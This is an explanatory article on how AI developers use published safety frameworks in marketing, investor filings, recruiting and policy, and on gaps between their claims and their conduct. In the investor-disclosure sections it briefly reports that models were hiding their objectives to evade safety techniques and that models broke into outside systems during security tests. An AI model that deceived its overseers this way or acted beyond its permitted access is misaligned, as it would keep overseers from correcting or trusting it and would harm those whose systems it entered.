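# How AI developers use their safety frameworks in marketing, recruiting and lobbying, compared with earlier industries' safety programs

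## What are AI safety frameworks, and what is safety branding?

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the abilities that would make an AI model dangerous and sets out the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. Some developers call theirs a scaling policy. The best known are the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes Claude; the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind. These frameworks cover very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, while other policies cover wrong or offensive answers.

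Developers also cite these frameworks to customers, investors, job candidates and lawmakers as evidence that the company can handle a dangerous technology. In 2024 the frameworks became part of the argument over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to have one. Nobody has settled whether advertising an AI safety promise makes it harder to break or easier to weaken while keeping it in name. Chemical makers, tobacco companies and nuclear operators promoted their own safety programs decades earlier, and their experience bears on that question.

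### One threshold and its safeguards

The core of a framework is what Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. The developer commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Biological weapons are the best example because the safeguards for them are in use.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Other developers set slightly different thresholds, as shown in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual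 assistance" to novices creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. None of the three quantifies the help, so whether a model reaches the threshold depends largely on who decides that the help is significant.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements. If it met either condition, they ran comprehensive tests. If they could not show that the model was well below the threshold, the company had to treat it as having crossed that threshold.

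In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards switched on, before it had decided whether the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company wanted to develop and refine the safeguards before they were needed, and might remove them if further testing showed that the model didn't require them.

Those safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Some of them limit misuse. Separate AI models called classifiers scan what users type and what Claude writes, in real time, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that consistently gets past the safeguards, and runs slower checks to catch attacks the classifiers miss. The rest of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic counts more than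 100 security controls for this purpose. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, copying them out under that limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft.

ASL-3 has stated limits. Anthropic does not aim to stop a user from extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It designed the security mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, and largely not against the intelligence services of major states. Anthropic has kept these measures, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, commits it to maintaining or improving them. In October it reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that, by its own assessment, it had met a goal it set itself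 of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined.

A framework also needs to cover the case where a model is ready before its safeguards are. A promise to stop training or deployment in that case is a pause commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. However, it did pause the general release of new advanced models that November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

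### From the White House to Seoul

The frameworks developed alongside a series of pledges to governments. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments, with no legal force, to manage the risks of their technology. METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy the same year, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

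Later that May, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more companies joined afterwards. METR counted twelve of these companies that had published protocols by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. California, New York and the European Union have since made such documents a legal requirement for the largest developers.

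That leaves eight signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which seven experts graded nine leading developers, urged four of them to publish a full framework. These were Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, and two companies that had signed at Seoul two years before, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

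The twelve published frameworks also vary widely. METR found capability thresholds, the "if" in an if-then commitment, in only nine of them. Cohere's framework focuses on malware, insecure code, discriminatory outputs and similar risks, which are real problems but far less severe than catastrophes. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a safety framework while promising much less than another company with one.

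### Branding, washing and the distance between paper and practice

Safety branding is the use of a safety program to win customers, staff, investors or political goodwill. A program used this way may or may not work. Anthropic, for example, publicised ASL-3 widely, and its classifiers do block dangerous requests. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak against the newest version of the classifiers. This is the company's claim about its own product, but its bounty gives outsiders a reason to disprove it.

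Safetywashing is branding that claims more safety than the company's conduct delivers. The word copies "greenwashing", but safetywashing is harder to prove because, unlike a factory's emissions, the safety of an advanced AI model has no agreed measure. Even developers struggle to assess it. In the post that introduced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The fairer test for safetywashing is therefore whether a company's conduct matches its claims, rather than whether it meets an ideal standard of safety.

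The Future of Life Institute's panel applied something close to that test. It concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were inconsistent with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has strong views about AI companies, and the panel's grades are judgements rather than measurements. Still, the panel was right to compare leaders' statements with their companies' actions.

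Two older terms from the study of organisations help describe how such a gap opens. One is self-regulation, which means rules that a company or industry writes and enforces for itself. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard and put it into effect. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, whereas the earlier version had excluded only those working for a state. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic needed nobody else's permission to make it.

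Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. The mildest case on record comes from Anthropic's review of the RSP's first year, published on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could matter more because a weak test can place a model below a threshold it has passed. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each instance, and outsiders know about the lapses because the company disclosed them.

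### What the audiences can give or withhold

Customers bring in revenue and can switch to a rival. Most of them have no direct stake in whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, and they probably see a safety framework as a sign that the developer is careful in general.

A safety framework may reassure the investors who fund AI training that the company controls its risks. It may also worry them, because a company that follows its framework might hold back a profitable product. In the amended prospectus for its November 2026 move to the stock market, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research, as Zinner (2026) described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed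 revenue target.

Skilled researchers are scarce, which gives staff unusual power to turn down an offer, resign or report a breach. They can also see information that the other groups cannot. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic must share unredacted reports on its models' risks with at least 200 employees, while customers see only the public version. The company must also offer channels for anonymous complaints about violations.

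Legislators can write a framework's contents into law, pass stricter requirements, or not legislate at all. Developers have wanted different things from legislators at different times. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety.

### The race to the top

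Anthropic has been open about the fact that it also wrote the RSP to influence others. In version 2.2, it called its approach "exportable" and said it hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies and perhaps inform regulators. Its 2026 post explains the reasoning in more detail. Making safeguards a condition of launching a model was meant to force progress within the company. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would compete to strengthen their safeguards instead of cutting them to save time. It hoped similar policies would become an industry norm, and then perhaps law. It also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act.

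Anthropic judges that the last of these hopes largely failed, because test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. It considers the race to the top a success, pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months and that governments later drew on the same principles.

Anthropic probably supplied the template for other companies' safety frameworks, and the Seoul summit much of the pressure to adopt one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, supports Anthropic's account of its influence, noting that eleven other companies followed it and many modelled their frameworks on the RSP. But the order of events also fits another explanation, because METR had introduced the concept and governments were asking for commitments before the RSP appeared. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*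 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents the twelve frameworks as a product of the Seoul summit. That is plausible for most of them but too simple for the three that came first. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the other nine entered later editions, after companies had made a public promise to governments.

Publicity was part of the design of AI safety frameworks. A rival has a reason to copy a safety policy only if it would otherwise lose something, such as a contract, a good recruit or a friendly hearing in a legislature. Safety branding puts companies without a policy at that disadvantage. However, most customers, recruits and legislators can read the policy but can't inspect the tests and security controls behind it. A developer that wanted only their support could be tempted to publish a comparable policy and skimp on the tests and controls.

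METR's comparison is at least consistent with that worry. All twelve frameworks have provisions on oversight and future updates, but a third lack any condition for halting development, the promise most likely to be expensive to keep. The tally is not evidence of anyone's motives, and some of the companies without such a condition may be further from building a dangerous model. It does suggest that publicity's effect on a safety program will depend on whether the people who can punish a lapse can also see it, and in AI the developer's own staff are best placed to see one.

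## How do developers present their frameworks to customers and investors?

Developers tend to cite their safety frameworks by name on transparency pages and in announcements of new models. With business customers they talk more about protecting data, and with investors more about safety as part of the company's character. Such general talk is much harder to test than a framework's specific promises, which outsiders can compare with later conduct. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a claim that no later event could clearly disprove, crediting the company with "an obsession with safety and public benefit" from the start (quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

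### Where the frameworks appear

Anthropic gives its framework the most prominence in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments. The RSP comes first, under risk assessment, as it did in the August 2025 edition. By July 2026 Anthropic had added the Frontier Compliance Framework under the same heading, a document it wrote to comply with California's law on advanced AI. The company invites feedback on the hub from "the AI community and policymakers", which suggests that customers aren't the main audience.

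Developers also cite their frameworks when they launch products. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards alongside Claude Opus 4. Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, and said it was treating the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework. Google mentioned its tests under the Frontier Safety Framework when it launched Gemini 3 that November. Readers learn from these announcements that the developer has taken precautions. They may also conclude that the model is powerful enough to need them, which could help sell it.

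Developers also reassure business customers about data protection. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of corporate safety language, quotes OpenAI's promise to enterprise customers that "we don't train our models on your organization's data by default". It also reports that companies cite their compliance with European privacy law and American health-privacy law. A hospital has an obvious reason to ask about these protections. They have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but a company can present them, like its weapons safeguards, as evidence that it is responsible.

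Anthropic's website for its share offering presents safety as one of several reasons to buy the stock. It describes the company as a public benefit corporation "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks". The site's video for investors has eleven chapters, including one on "Frontier and safety research", one on enterprise strategy, and three named after the large companies Bristol Myers Squibb, Accenture and AIG.

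### What the companies mean by safety

A study by De and colleagues helps show how the frameworks fit into developers' wider public messaging. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They analysed the top 25 results for each company, 75 documents in all. Of these, 38 were updates, such as posts about new policies or committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and nine were help or research documents. The researchers finished collecting documents in July 2025.

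The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which is the study of both what a text asserts and how its wording establishes authority. They first labelled passages by subject, such as developers' responsibilities or the limits of enforcement. They then labelled features of the language, including metaphors and expressions of caution. Finally, they compared the patterns across documents and looked for what the companies had left out. Two of the researchers developed the labels together and tried them on samples, and one of them then applied the finished set to all the documents.

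De and colleagues found that in these documents, the companies spread responsibility for preventing accidents widely. Developers promise to test their models, and they say governments should provide guidance and users should avoid trusting a chatbot too much. The companies are much vaguer about who would be accountable, which the researchers define as being obliged to explain and justify actual harm.

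In the study, the frameworks are one part of how companies establish their authority. Anthropic pointed to its "clearly-articulated policy on catastrophic risks" and its AI Safety Levels. OpenAI cited its preparedness work, committees and expert advisers. Google pointed to its rules on prohibited uses and its contributions to outside schemes, including a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic also compared its model evaluations with the monitoring of nuclear plants and the flight testing of aircraft. Those comparisons are flattering, because both industries have outside regulators who can keep a plant shut or an aircraft grounded.

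Companies also described safety as a process that never ends, telling readers that they couldn't find every problem before release and would keep testing, monitoring and adjusting. That is a fair account of how people learn about new technology, but it makes failure hard to define, since a company can present almost any bad result as a lesson for the next version. Capability thresholds are valuable partly because they set a point at which the company must act.

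An interpretive study can't show how common these patterns are across everything the companies publish, or whether they persuade anyone. De and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain who the companies were writing for. They also start from a broad idea of safety that covers inclusion, equal access and accountability. A researcher who cared mainly about biological weapons might find the same documents sensibly focused.

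The researchers also removed marketing material that they judged irrelevant to safety, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses. Their results therefore describe official safety statements better than they describe sales pitches. The finding on accountability still looks solid because it needs little interpretation. Google, for example, urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law until thorough research showed that existing law had failed.

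### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The filing includes a draft prospectus with a long section on what could go wrong. Unlike an advertisement, this section is biased toward pessimism, because a shareholder who received a clear warning will have a harder time suing over a loss.

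Anthropic's filing was gloomier than most. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Elon Musk's SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risks Anthropic listed ranged from losing key staff to the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders called the company "deeply values-driven".

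The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) connects safety with the company's legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the same arrangements, and neither cover mentions the RSP.

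An investor who cares about safety is therefore relying heavily on the people in charge. This may be more durable than relying on a framework, which Anthropic has rewritten several times, but it is also less specific. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, was unimpressed by the trust as a safeguard. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) presents it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and one that the founders and employees can overrule together.

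The RSP reached investors more directly when Anthropic told them in an amended prospectus that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under a safety framework, that result is a reason for caution, but shareholders may see it as evidence that the business is on track. Mowshowitz concluded that using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors can't tell from the threshold which reading will prevail when the two conflict.

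#### What safety earns and costs

In its risk factors, Anthropic presents the commercial value of safety mainly as something it could lose. In a passage reproduced in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company warned that "any safety-related controversy or incident, whether actual or perceived" could significantly damage its business, whoever was at fault. It also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An accident could hurt any AI company, but one that has sold itself on safety probably has more to lose, which gives it a commercial reason both to prevent accidents and to play them down.

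Anthropic also listed ways its principles might cost it money. The company said that regulators had used its disclosures to justify tougher scrutiny than they applied to "less transparent competitors". It said the regulation it supports could restrict its products, affect when it releases new models, or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company also warned of a political backlash.

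These passages are weak evidence that Anthropic's commitments are more than advertising. A company has little to gain from telling shareholders that its beliefs may slow it down, but lawyers put every plausible cost into a prospectus, and the passages describe what "could" happen without estimating how much revenue is at stake. Lansing thinks even this candour benefits Anthropic, because a company that is vocal about the dangers looks trustworthy to a suspicious public.

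Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more concrete case. The company had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and said that customers might delay purchases, abandon them, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

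Here Anthropic held to a principle even as a very large customer left. The principle was a limit on how people may use its models, not a safeguard that the RSP required after a test. The episode shows that the company will give up some revenue for its values, but not what it would do if a capability threshold blocked a profitable launch.

#### How the company describes its safeguards

Anthropic describes its protections less confidently to investors than elsewhere. It told them that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and might be out of date, and that some people had already got around them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In its Transparency Hub, the company had reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak against its newest weapons classifiers. Both statements can be true, because the classifiers are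 only one part of the protection and a universal jailbreak is only one kind of attack. A customer who read only the hub would probably be more reassured than an investor who read only the prospectus.

Anthropic stated in its prospectus that its most capable models had demonstrated abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. In May 2025 it had been less sure whether Claude Opus 4 had such abilities. Its models had improved a great deal by the time of the filing, which may explain the firmer language. The prospectus presents these abilities as a business risk, while the RSP treats them as a reason for safeguards.

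Anthropic told investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour. As a result, it said, its ability to measure how well the models' aims match human intentions "may decline", according to Nolan. Claude also writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it. The admission about measurement matters most for the framework, because an if-then commitment depends on somebody noticing that its condition has been met. If the tests get worse as the models get better, a developer could follow its framework faithfully and still miss the danger.

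The investor video has a chapter on the insurer AIG. The company also warned that a catastrophic AI accident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

Before the filing, Anthropic had disclosed, and ABC News had reported, that its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a review published in September, the company attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration that had left the models connected to the internet and to recklessness on the models' part. Ortutay lists involvement in cyberattacks among the dangers that Anthropic described to investors. The company also warned more generally of "a risk" that autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention". Smaller actions of that kind had already happened, which makes the warning more credible and its conditional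 wording seem rather mild.

#### Too alarming or not alarming enough

Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had been frank. Nolan called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. They were judging the disclosures by different standards. Few prospectuses mention human extinction, but Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Compared with that estimate, a sentence noting that people inside and outside the company have raised "concerns" is restrained.

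A prospectus protects shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second one for everybody else. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already meets part of this need. It calls for published risk reports, which are the natural place to look for dangers to the public, and has rules on their contents, redactions and external review. However, Anthropic wrote these rules itself, whereas securities law governs what it tells shareholders.

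### The dispute over the name

Some critics object to the frameworks' names as well as their contents. In AI, "scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Calling a policy "responsible scaling" implies that a developer can do this responsibly, which is disputed. Simeon Campos, who founded the French risk management organisation SaferAI, proposed in 2023 that companies call the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. That name makes clear that nobody can force the company to comply, and it doesn't imply that scaling should continue.

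The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, argued more broadly that the frameworks convey unjustified confidence. Renaming them wouldn't fix that, because a document with numbered safety levels and matching safeguards can suggest that the developer knows where the dangers begin and what will contain them, even if the text is full of caveats.

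Developers' documents partly address both complaints. Anthropic has kept the RSP's original name but discusses it under the heading of its "voluntary commitments", which is close to Campos's wording. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use neither "responsible" nor "scaling" in their frameworks' titles. On confidence, Anthropic presents its approach as provisional. In a statement quoted by De and colleagues, it promised to adapt its frameworks and to learn from "both successes and failures along the way". Its later admissions about ambiguous biology tests and the limits of measurement fit that description.

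This is a reasonable defence of the policy's text, but a weaker defence of its title. Many customers will see the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" without reading the policy, so the caveats can't correct the impression it gives them. The name also fits less well since Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment, because a promise to stop under certain conditions was a large part of what distinguished responsible scaling from ordinary scaling. The word "voluntary" in Campos's alternative is no longer quite accurate either, now that some governments require such documents.

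### Do buyers care?

There is little evidence that customers weigh the frameworks when choosing an AI supplier, and most of it is indirect. An analyst in Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* gives costs and trust as examples of what matters to businesses. A framework might contribute to trust, but so might reliable service, good data protection or stable prices, which enterprise buyers experience more directly.

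Anthropic's sales don't show whether its safety commitments win or lose customers. The company reported $17.0 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and over 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. It dropped its general pause commitment midway through that year of growth, and customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers over it. But demand for AI was rising so fast that the total wouldn't reveal a modest loss of safety-minded buyers or a modest gain from the company's reputation.

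Mowshowitz considered the third quarter disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed unpopular models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and problems with data retention. His explanation is mainly about product quality and doesn't mention safety frameworks. This is one commentator's view, but the concern about data retention fits with the assurances OpenAI gives its enterprise customers, and buyers seem to ask first what will happen to their own information.

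The buying process would provide better evidence. A customer might use a procurement questionnaire to ask whether a supplier has capability thresholds and who checks them, or sign a contract that lets it leave if the developer breaks its framework. Under terms like these, a developer could lose a customer's goodwill by cutting corners. Without them, a developer can benefit from the reputation a framework brings even if its customers take little notice of whether it complies.

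State attorneys general have also raised concerns with OpenAI about how ChatGPT affects children. Families have sued the company, alleging that the chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide or failed to discourage it, and OpenAI has introduced parental controls and other protections for teenagers. These complaints concern the product's effect on individual users, while the Preparedness Framework covers catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could follow the framework fully and still lose in court.

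## What role do the frameworks play in recruiting and keeping staff?

Some of the researchers AI developers compete to hire choose an employer for its safety record. An engineer who joins a developer may learn within months how seriously colleagues take its safety framework. A safety promise can therefore help a developer hire, but the people it attracts are likely to notice if the developer breaks it.

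Recruiters seem to talk about the company's mission more than its safety framework. The best-known complaints from staff have also mostly been about issues other than the framework, such as a broken promise of resources or the race to build more powerful AI.

### Hiring for the mission

A reputation for safety is useful to Anthropic in recruiting because it is harder for competitors to copy than a high salary. In August 2026, Anthropic had just over 2,500 employees and was hoping for a stock market value of $2 trillion. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that it was offering some software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. But it was competing for top researchers with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which can match almost any salary.

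Anthropic also told investors in its S-1 that talent was "one of our most important advantages" and that it needed to recruit and keep exceptional people "who share our mission", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. It warned that tighter immigration rules could make hiring harder.

Anthropic emphasizes its mission to applicants early. Its careers page uses the word "mission" six times, and every candidate has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were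 joining for the right reasons.

The question about the stock is a good one. Employees who own shares lose money when the company holds back a product, and a pause would be harder to carry out if staff resented it. But candidates can easily fake the answer, and some spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching. They can also learn from earlier applicants, one of whom wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it.

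Posts on Blind suggest that in 2025, when Anthropic's RSP still contained a general commitment to pause, interviewers were already asking candidates whether they would accept the sacrifice a pause would require. Anthropic has continued to ask this of candidates since February 2026, although it no longer makes that commitment.

Frameworks appear more directly in job advertisements for the staff who will carry them out. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, to lead the work under its Preparedness Framework. The advertisement probably appealed to people who already cared about catastrophic risk, but the framework served mainly to describe the job.

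### What staff can see and report

Anthropic also wrote the RSP to influence its own employees. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic called the policy "an internal forcing function" that showed a large and growing workforce that safeguards mattered. A product team that couldn't launch without safeguards had a reason to help build them, and safety staff could point to a written rule instead of winning the argument each time.

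The company credits this pressure with improving its weapons classifiers. It might have built them anyway, but they were ready for the first model it thought might need them.

The current RSP requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on. An employee who wants one of the listed safeguards can warn that the company will miss a public goal, which is a weaker argument than saying a launch would break the policy.

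Staff also need a way to object. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, employees could anonymously report a possible violation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of an employer, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic wrote these protections itself, whereas SB 1047 would have put whistleblower protections into law.

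The current policy still allows anonymous complaints. At least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports. That minimum is less than a tenth of the workforce, but far more people than could easily keep a serious lapse secret.

One of Anthropic's other safety measures could discourage employees from speaking up. The company plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This is a sensible precaution against theft and sabotage, and the logs might provide evidence of a violation. But employees may doubt that a complaint is anonymous if they know software is analysing their work.

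Anthropic's employees also have a formal role in governing the company. Anthropic told investors it would issue staff a special class of stock with votes on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's public mission, staff could help the founders override it. Whether that makes Anthropic safer depends on what the employees want, and many of them now own valuable shares.

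### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a broken promise to safety staff. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, and invited researchers and engineers to apply. The offer was valuable to people who needed scarce chips to run experiments.

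Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge was hard to enforce because it covered four years, so the company could say that the rest would come later.

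The pledge was not part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published five months later. The framework covers tests and safeguards for particular models, not the budget for long-term research, so OpenAI could have followed it and still left the superalignment team short of resources. Safety branding makes that distinction harder to see, because a recruit may regard a framework and a research budget as parts of the same promise.

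Outsiders couldn't measure how OpenAI divided up its chips, so they learned about the shortfall only because staff took the risk of talking. That same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Leike joined Anthropic, so OpenAI's broken promise helped a competitor with a better reputation for safety.

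### The Anthropic resignations

Safety staff also resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, left in February and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". In it, he discussed much more than AI and didn't accuse the company of violating the RSP.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. He worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general knowledge and ability, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

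Coxon didn't allege a breach of the RSP either. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually lead people to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

Some people suspected that Coxon's departure was a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's share offering. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt this, since no bank selling shares wants such headlines weeks before the sale. Coxon also left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, although he kept his stake in OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that a company that recruits people who worry about extinction will sometimes lose one of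 them because of that worry.

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he also said that current models posed little risk, citing a company risk report of the kind the RSP requires. His statement suggests that Anthropic could follow its policy and still be heading for a danger that the policy doesn't prevent.

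### Staff speak up together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was voluntary, so the number of signatories isn't a measure of how common their view is, but it is large for an industry that relies on a small pool of specialists.

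They addressed the letter to the government, not their employers, and didn't allege that anyone had broken a framework. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its current RSP to explain why it dropped its general pause commitment. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other developers didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. An employer with that position could welcome the letter without changing its plans.

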